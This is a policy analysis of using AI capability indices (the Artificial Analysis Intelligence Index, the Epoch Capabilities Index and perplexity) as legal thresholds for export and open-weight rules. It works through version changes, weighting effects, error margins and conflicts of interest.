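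Neither measure tracks harm closely. General knowledge, mathematics and programming scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the proposed formula includes no test of that ability. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability. A general score may identify models that deserve a closer look, but dangerous abilities have to be tested afterwards, in the risk evaluation that the Act requires.

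The Act's procedures would also make it difficult to keep a benchmark threshold current. The Commission can change the measures in Article 51 through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the threshold were updated every six months, each update could be out of date by the time it took effect. A practical alternative would be a delegated act that fixed the method and let the Commission publish the current reference model and tests separately. Open-weight developers below 10^25 FLOP could then check whether a model met the threshold before releasing it.

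## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a weighted average whose contents change

China's draft catalogue refers to mainstream public evaluations without naming one. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an obvious candidate because it is well known and combines several tests into one score. Artificial Analysis is a private company that tests and ranks AI models. On 8 December 2026, Huxiu's *Chinese Models All Drop Out of the Top Ten* (2026) reported that American models held all of the first ten places. If the catalogue had been in force and relied on this ranking, its rank test would have covered no Chinese model.

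Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had been third in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). American companies released stronger models in the months between, but Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in the index.

### How the score is calculated

The index is a weighted average of results on nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The table shows the current version, 5.0.1, as Artificial Analysis describes it in its methodology. A benchmark counts as private if its questions or answers are secret.

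| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work in long business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
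| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts without guessing | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions in many fields | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

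A model that passes 60% of Terminal-Bench-Science gets 9 index points from it. The firm converts AA-Briefcase results to percentages because they are Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led this test with 1,812, which becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index score. The firm reserves the right to change the conversion as models improve.

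Artificial Analysis runs all nine tests itself, although other organisations designed seven of them. It gives every model the same prompts and scaffolding. It uses a standard temperature (a setting that controls how much answers vary between attempts) unless the model's developer recommends another.

A model's score can depend on who runs the test. Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf test, sends each model the original PDF. Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses a different grader, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A law that used such a test would also have to specify who runs it.

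Language models grade at least part of the work on five of the tests, which together make up 60% of the index's weight. The graders all come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the three companies whose models filled the top ten in December. For AA-Briefcase, the firm uses a panel of three models to reduce any bias towards models from a grader's own family. Under a rule based on the index, any remaining bias could affect who needed a licence.

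Smaller choices also affect the index. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include images. A model that cannot process images receives only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. This could lower the model's score by up to 27 points on the test and 2.7 on the index. Version 5 introduced this disadvantage, since the earlier version of the test used only questions without images.

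A closed model can also lose points if its developer's service blocks a question. The firm considers the effect now too small to matter. But a rule that restricted high-scoring models would give developers a reason to block more questions.

### One model, several scores

Many models have an effort setting that determines how long they work on an answer. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose the effort setting, so a rule on releasing weights should use the setting with the highest score.

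Copies of the ranking differ in how they list these settings. lmlearning.cn's *AI Model Intelligence Index Ranking* (2026), dated 31 May, gives each setting its own row. GPT-5.5 takes second, third and sixth place, and the top ten rows include two Chinese models, Qwen3.7 Max and Kimi K2.6. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), dated a week later, has one row per model and three Chinese models in its top ten. Qwen3.7 Max is the only Chinese model in both top tens. Listing settings separately does not explain the whole discrepancy, because the first copy has 201 entries and the second has 85.

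Some entries describe a service rather than a single set of weights. The September ranking included "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)", in which a second model, the fallback, takes over some requests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems of this kind. Other scores are provisional estimates. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps a public gallery of model designs, lists Artificial Analysis's estimate for a model when its independent evaluation is still pending. A law that used the index would have to specify whether an estimate counts.

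The announcement of version 5 gives its headline scores as whole numbers, with no margin of error. The number of tasks in each test allows a rough estimate of that margin. If a model passes half the tasks on every test, and the tasks are a random sample of the work that the test represents, a test with n tasks has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, which is 6.0 for the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. Multiplying each test's error by its weight, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.5 index points, excluding AA-Briefcase. A model's score could therefore be 3 points too high or too low. Part of this error cancels when two models take the same tests, so their order is more reliable than either score.

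### Nine versions in 2026

Artificial Analysis has published the index since January 2024. In 2026 it released nine versions, including four in September. The next table shows the versions since August 2025 that changed the list of tests.

| Version | Released | Added or upgraded | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR | None |
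| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | None |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
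| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

Not one of the ten tests in the January version was still in the October version in its original form.

Saturation was a common reason for removing a test. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 replaced tests that the leading models had mastered. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis moved towards agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It expected the new tests to distinguish more clearly between the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

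Artificial Analysis also wanted to make the index harder to game, so in version 4.2 it doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches, but that the field was now moving too fast to wait for version 5. This was a reasonable decision for a publisher, but if a law had depended on the index, it would have changed companies' legal duties at short notice.

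Scores can change even when the list of tests stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced several of its graders and reported that scores rose slightly while rankings stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026). While version 4.0 was in use, the firm replaced two graders and adjusted the scale of GDPval-AA without changing the version number. A law that named a version would therefore also need to give a date.

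The following table gives the scores that the firm's announcements and the May copy report for the same models under different versions.

| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 or v4.1.1 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 44 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 44 | 32 |

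A rule for models that scored 55 or more would have covered Kimi K3 in July. When version 4.3 came out in September, the rule would have covered no models, because the top models scored 53. In October it would have covered at least three. A threshold of 50 would have been no steadier. MEO Advisors' copy shows eight companies with a model above 50 in early June, on version 4.0. After introducing version 4.1, Artificial Analysis counted only two for the same period.

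Ranks usually change less than scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark results to estimate how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services was falling. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the order of the models (an agreement of 0.998), but it moved the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift compared with the original estimate of a 0.73 fall.

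But two adjacent models can change places even when the ranking is stable overall, and a rank threshold depends on the order of the models at the cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 to 70 on version 3.0, according to Aigazine. On version 4.0, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 49 to 48.

Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale, whereas the Intelligence Index compares current models on current tests. The Progress Index suits historical questions, such as how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures. A fixed score threshold would fit the Progress Index better, but a law that cited only "the Artificial Analysis index" could refer to either one.

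### What version 5 changed

Version 5 gives only 35% of its weight to tests carried over unchanged from version 4.3. It gives another 35% to tests with revised questions and 30% to two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science.

Huxiu reports that version 5 gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions or answers, up from 45%, which matches Artificial Analysis's own figures. Huxiu also reports that four complex agent tasks have 55% of the weight. That is the combined weight of AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, at 15% each, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 10%.

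However, the 55% figure leaves out AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis also describes as an agentic benchmark. Including it raises the share to 60%, compared with 40% in version 4.3 counted the same way.

The change in the index's contents between versions 4.3 and 5 raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 4 points and lowered GLM-5.3's by 12. The gap between them grew from 9 points to 25, although neither model had changed.

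The two new tests were especially hard for open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 59%. Each test has a 15% weight in the index. Together they make up 30% of the weight but account for 37% of the gap between the two models, or 9.6 of 26 points.

Huxiu argues that the private questions exposed models that had trained for the old public tests, but the results only partly support this. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leaders was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which both have public questions. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index and very hard, so a real weakness in long research tasks would explain the low scores at least as well as the use of private questions in other tests could.

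Part of the wider gap also comes from removing easy problems. The firm cut the 70 problems in CritPt v2 to 40 by removing 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models had also solved all 30 of the removed problems, they would have scored 84% and 78% on the full set. Removing problems that both models can solve multiplies the gap by 70/40, or 1.75, even though neither model's abilities have changed. This helps buyers distinguish between strong models, but it makes a gap in index points a poor measure of a national lead.

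### Why Chinese models left the top ten

On 8 December, tenth place required 51 points, according to Huxiu. MiniMax-M4, the highest Chinese model, was twelfth with 47.

The score gap shows the two causes fairly clearly. Artificial Analysis reports that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader on version 5, compared with a gap of 3 points on version 4.3. The gap was 9 points when version 4.3 came out, so the 3-point figure must include a newer model, presumably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released four days before version 5. The change of version therefore seems to have widened the gap by about 9 points.

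By December the leading American model had 65 points and the best Chinese model 47, so the gap had grown by 6 points to 18. New models explain most of that growth. The leading American score rose by 7 points and the leading Chinese score by 1. The 1-point Chinese rise may not reflect progress, because Huxiu describes MiniMax-M4 as level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 46 in October. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt in November, which could have raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

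About 9 of the 15 points by which the gap grew came with the new version, and about 6 came with later changes, mainly new model releases. The split is approximate because points on different versions are not equivalent. Huxiu's comparison with January, when the gap was 4 points on version 4.0, therefore mixes the two causes.

The fall in rank came from the November releases, since version 5 alone would have left a Chinese model in the top ten. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol all came out after version 5 and scored above every Chinese model. Without those three, MiniMax-M4 would have ranked ninth. Without MiniMax-M4 as well, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have ranked ninth instead of thirteenth.

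Without version 4.3 scores for the November models, it is not possible to say whether a Chinese model would still be in the top ten on that version. The firm's announcements also give scores for only some models, so they do not show how many places each one lost in October. GLM-5.3 probably lost many. In September it was only 3 points behind the sixth-placed model, but on version 5 it scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, inexpensive model.

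An export rule based on the index would therefore have loosened, even though the Chinese models could still do everything they could in September, including anything dangerous.

### How new weights alone can reverse an order

The firm changed its tests and their weights together, but changing the weights alone can alter who is covered. Suppose an index has three tests, and each of two models' scores on them stay the same while the weights change. The weight on knowledge falls from 50% to 20%, the weight on research rises from 20% to 50%, and the weight on coding stays at 30%.

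| | Knowledge | Coding | Research | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 60 | 40 | 66 | 54 |
| Model Y | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

X goes from 4.5 points ahead of Y to 7.5 points behind. If a, b and c are the weights for knowledge, coding and research, written as fractions, X's lead over Y in points is 20a − 5b − 20c. With coding at 30%, moving 11.25 percentage points of weight from knowledge to research produces a tie, and moving more puts Y ahead.

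A score threshold of 65 covers X under the old index and neither model under the new one. A threshold of 60 covers both models under the old index but only Y under the new one.

Suppose a rank threshold covers the top ten models, and nine other models score above both X and Y on either index. The threshold then covers X before the change and Y after it. It always covers ten models, so the official in charge might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

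If X had been ahead on all three tests, no choice of weights could have reversed the order. Real models rarely lead on every test. When version 5 launched, six models each led at least one of its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5, which led three, was one point ahead overall of GPT-6 Astra, which led two. Whoever sets the weights strongly influences the order of models that close together.

### Freezing one version in law

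A legislature could avoid these changes by writing one version of the index into the law, including its date, tests, weights, graders and settings. A model's status under a score threshold would then change only if the model changed. If the law used a rank threshold instead, new models could still move a developer across the threshold, but changes to the tests could not.

Scores on a frozen version of the index rise quickly. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 launched in January. By 7 June, MEO Advisors' copy of the index listed at least 13 models above 51. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule. If models became dangerous at a score of 50, all 13 would deserve the same scrutiny. But a rule meant for the few most capable models would soon cover too many, and the index would eventually saturate.

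In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly object to judging all models by one set of benchmarks, arguing that every benchmark is the product of a particular era.

Freezing the index is also hard because it relies on other companies' models as graders. Artificial Analysis has twice had to replace a grader that a newer model had superseded and its developer had withdrawn. A government could choose open-weight graders and keep copies of them, but that would create a new index with somewhat different scores. The government would also need copies of the private tests, some of which belong to other companies.

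A statute that specified one version of the index would also preserve that version's mistakes. Until version 4.2, a 60-second time limit on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, could mark slow but correct code as a failure. The firm raised the limit to 300 seconds. If the old version had been written into a statute, that correction might have required an amendment.

### An index maintained by a public body

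A government could instead have a public body maintain an index. The body could consult developers before changing the index, give reasons for changes, announce each version months in advance and hear appeals from companies that dispute their scores. It could also test unreleased models in confidence, which would help a developer learn where its model stands before publishing the weights.

The body would need money to run the tests and staff who could write new ones when the old ones were no longer useful. Running the index on Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs $10.04 per task, compared with $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra, the cheapest of the ten leading models at the launch of version 5. Testing at low effort would save money but understate what a model can do.

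Consultation also takes time. The European Parliament and member states can take up to six months to examine a change to the AI Act's thresholds, while Artificial Analysis released four versions in one month. A public index would probably be less up to date than private ones. That is acceptable for a legal rule, provided that the index's tests still distinguish between models near the threshold.

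The body would still have to convert the threshold for each new version. Suppose the law set it at 50 on version 4.3 and the body wanted the equivalent on version 5. Adding the 4 points that GPT-6 Astra gained in the change gives 54, while subtracting the 12 that GLM-5.3 lost gives 38. A straight line through the two models' scores gives about 49. The body could fit a better curve by scoring many more models on both versions, but it would still have to choose which models to include, and that choice would determine who needed a licence.

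A public body might also choose weights that spared a favoured company. The example of X and Y shows how small a change in the weights would be enough. Publishing the results for each test would let outsiders recalculate the index with other weights and see who benefited from the official ones.

### The power of a private publisher

If a law referred to the current Artificial Analysis ranking, the firm would decide who needed a licence each time it added a test or changed a weight. It designed and updates the index to help people choose models. It would have no duty to consider the legal effect of an update, and it could stop publishing the index.

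Artificial Analysis also has customers among the companies it ranks. In a 2025 report, it advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter to AI laboratories and other businesses, and offered to support product launches with performance figures and "independent validation". This does not show that customers receive better scores. But at present a company gains only publicity from a good score, while under an export rule a laboratory might pay far more for a low score or for early notice of a change to the index.

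A developer would have trouble checking its own score because more than half the index now depends on private material. To find out whether an unreleased model was in the top ten, it would have to give Artificial Analysis access to the model. A Chinese developer would therefore have to show an unreleased model to a foreign company to comply with a Chinese export control.

American financial regulation once gave private credit ratings a comparable role. Rules for banks and funds referred to the ratings, and the rated companies paid the agencies that issued them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told federal regulators to remove such references from their rules.

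A regulator could reduce the risk by hiring Artificial Analysis under a contract that required advance notice of changes, access to the private tests, a ban on selling services to the companies it ranked and an appeals procedure. The regulator would then adopt each new version itself. The firm would have to give up part of its business to accept those terms, and the public would pay much of what a public index would cost.

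## Two single scales of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index and perplexity

Artificial Analysis scores jump when the tests change, because a harder test lowers a weighted average just as a weaker model does. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. Its scores can therefore stay roughly comparable as tests are added and removed, which a law with a fixed score threshold would need. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on another single scale, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and involves no tasks.

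### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and Epoch AI expects the benchmark to saturate quickly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower curve that can distinguish models over a wider range.

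A model of a given capability therefore gets different scores on different tests. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142. It solved 78% of the problems on a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

### Linking an old test to a new one

An example shows how the method links two tests. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a, where s is the score as a fraction. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and model P scores 73% on it and model Q 88%. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1 and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, P has a capability of 1 and Q of 2.

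Both models then take a new, harder test. Q scores 50%, so the test's difficulty equals Q's capability, which is 2. P scores 12%, so its log-odds are ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2. P's capability is one unit below the test's difficulty, so the slope must be about 2.

A stronger model, R, takes only the new test and scores 88%. Its capability is 2 + 2/2 = 3.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
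|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | not taken | 88% | 3 |

R and Q both scored 88%, but R took a harder test, so its estimated capability is higher. A legal threshold at a capability of 2.5 would correspond to 92% on the old test and 73% on the new one. A regulator could stop using the old test without changing the threshold.

The link depends entirely on P and Q, the models tested on both benchmarks. Without them, nobody could tell whether the new benchmark was harder or the models tested on it were weaker. Whoever maintains the scale must therefore test some of the same models on old and new benchmarks before retiring the old ones.

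### Fitting the whole scale at once

Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They also added a small penalty on large values, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data.

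The data covered about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark. To ensure enough overlap between the tests, the researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions. Other results came from outside sources, which often gave different models different scaffolding.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers, so OpenAI's o3 has a capability of 2.51 in the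 paper and 147 on the index.

Recent models would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, so their scores would be a poor measure of their capability. A chain of older models and intermediate tests connects them to WinoGrande, much as P and Q connect R to the old test, and each link can add some error.

### The record of November 2026 and the open-weight lag

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

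According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for other models was 6 points a year. Starting from o3's score in April 2025, a rise of 14 points a year would give a score of about 169 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five points, or four months, ahead of that trend.

The rate of progress determines how long a fixed threshold stays out of reach. A threshold 14 points above the best current model would be reached in a year at the faster rate and in more than two years at the slower one. The acceleration was also hard to foresee. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Epoch AI has since dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%.

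The index can also measure how long it takes an open-weight model to match a score after the best model of any kind reaches it. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that this lag averaged about three months. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 3.5 points.

Three months would be a short "policymaking runway" (NTIA's term). The EU can take six months to examine a change to the AI Act's thresholds, so open-weight models could match a newly dangerous closed model before such a change took effect.

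The lag is an average over many models, and the figure for any one of them is much less certain. Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be as large as the lag itself.

### A threshold within the margin of error

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each leading reasoning model. The table shows which of three such models would be restricted if a law set its threshold at 146. The result depends on whether the law uses Epoch's best estimate, the lower end of the interval or the upper end.

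| Model | Best estimate | 90% interval | Restricted by best estimate? | By lower end? | By upper end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | No | No | Yes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

A rule based on the lower end would restrict a model only when there is strong evidence that it exceeds the threshold, while one based on the upper end would restrict any model that might plausibly exceed it. The upper end makes more sense for published weights because nobody can undo a release.

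The choice also affects how developers behave. Models with few test results tend to have wide intervals. If the law used the upper end, a developer whose model scored just below the threshold could benefit from running more tests, because a narrower interval might fall entirely below the threshold. If the law used the lower end, a developer whose model scored just above the threshold would have a reason to avoid testing to keep the interval wide.

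A 90% interval describes how precisely the available results determine a score if the method's assumptions are right. It does not account for leaked test questions or for models whose abilities do not fit on a single scale.

Rank thresholds have the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 capability units of one another. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the whole top ten was within about four and a half months of progress. Neighbouring models were about 0.02 units apart on average.

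The difference between first and tenth place was still meaningful. Ho and colleagues also related capability to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By their formula, an increase of 0.2 units roughly doubles that length. But the difference between tenth and eleventh place, which a top-ten rule depends on, could easily be due to measurement error.

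### When new results change old scores

Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so a new result for one model can change another model's score. In the earlier example, suppose someone retests Q on the new benchmark and it scores 56% instead of 50%. The benchmark now looks slightly easier, with a difficulty of 1.89 and a slope of 2.23. R's estimated capability falls from 3 to 2.78, although nobody has retested R, so a threshold of 2.9 would no longer cover it.

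In the real index, one result has less influence because many others constrain the same estimates. But the set of benchmarks also changes; the paper used 38, and Epoch AI now uses 41. Each addition can shift earlier scores a little, so a law would have to give a date for the scores it uses, as it would for the Artificial Analysis index.

Linking the tests makes scores comparable over time, but the choice of tests still affects the scale and which models come out ahead. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without adding any information. Adding several similar coding tests would likewise tilt the index towards models good at coding.

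Anthropic's internal version of the index suggests how large this effect can be. The online profile *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added many benchmarks. It warns that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable, because few results connect the internal tests with the public ones. In figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic's Research* (2026), Anthropic's version scores o1 at 142.5, almost the same as Epoch's, but scores o3 at 149, which is above Epoch's 90% interval. A threshold of 148 would therefore cover o3 on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch's.

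A regulator could prevent retroactive changes by fixing the difficulty and slope of each approved benchmark. It would calculate a new model's capability from those values, and approve a new benchmark only after enough models had been tested on both it and the old ones. A later result for one model could then not change the legal status of another. But an early mistake in a benchmark's difficulty would stay in the scale until the regulator corrected it.

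Fixed values would also help developers work out a model's capability before release. Epoch has published the code for its index, so a developer could run the approved tests on an unreleased model and apply the formula. For benchmarks with secret questions, an outside organisation would have to run the test.

A regulator with its own copy would also depend less on Epoch and its funders. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the index, paid for the original paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch says the index is its own independent product.

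### One number for many skills

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, and that they made the assumption because it was the simplest version to try. They then checked how well the number predicted each model's actual scores. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25.

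The errors show some specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An earlier Epoch analysis found that two numbers explained most of the variation in scores, one for general capability and one for a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, which Epoch called "Claudiness".

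A good general score is useful to a buyer even if it hides some specialisation, but the hidden part may matter most for a law meant to prevent a particular harm. Of the 38 benchmarks in the paper, only Cybench was designed to test hacking. A developer could greatly improve a model's hacking ability with little effect on its overall score, especially if the extra training made the model worse at other things.

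Epoch has partly addressed this by publishing separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Lawmakers could ask for a similar scale for hacking or biology, but it would require enough benchmarks in that field and enough models tested on several of them. Ho and colleagues describe the need for sufficient data as the method's main practical constraint.

### Near the limits of the hardest test

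The logistic curve is almost flat at both ends, where a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score. On the new test in the earlier example, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.02 to the estimated capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.35. A perfect score would imply infinite capability if the fitting procedure did not penalise large values.

Faulty questions make this worse. If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a perfect model might score 98%, and the formula would count the missing points as a limit on its ability. The method therefore needs at least one benchmark that the strongest model still often fails.

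New, very hard benchmarks have the opposite weakness. Most models score close to zero on them at first, so their exact difficulty is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on one could then get too high a capability score, which would come down as more models were tested on that benchmark.

As a result, the index can be least precise for the most capable models, which a legal threshold is most likely to target. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval is almost seven points wide, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. It extends further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect when the tests are better at ruling out a low capability than a high one.

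Better tests may not arrive in time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 review by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the skills AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

Text prediction has no hardest question, so it can track progress after models have mastered the available tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should use text prediction as a shared measure.

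Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would commit not to train models beyond a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. In an essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued more broadly that companies should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step (covered by Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

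These limits concern the pace of development and would determine which models a company may build, including models it never releases. An export control or open-weight rule has to specify whether a company may publish a model's weights, which these limits would not settle for models below the limit.

Perplexity comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. To measure perplexity, a tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formulas are

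L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

L is called log-perplexity or loss, and lower values mean better prediction. Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a line of code probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.05, and −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. Dividing by four gives a loss of about 0.75, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

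OpenAI measures its models' loss on a sample of internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

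In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

The faster rate comes from less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

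### Why tokens and texts matter

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and companies use different ones. Suppose another company's tokenizer splits the same line of code into six tokens instead of four, and its model also gives the line a probability of 0.05. The two models predict the line equally well, but the second company divides 3.0 by six and gets a loss of 0.50, while the first gets 0.75. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop.

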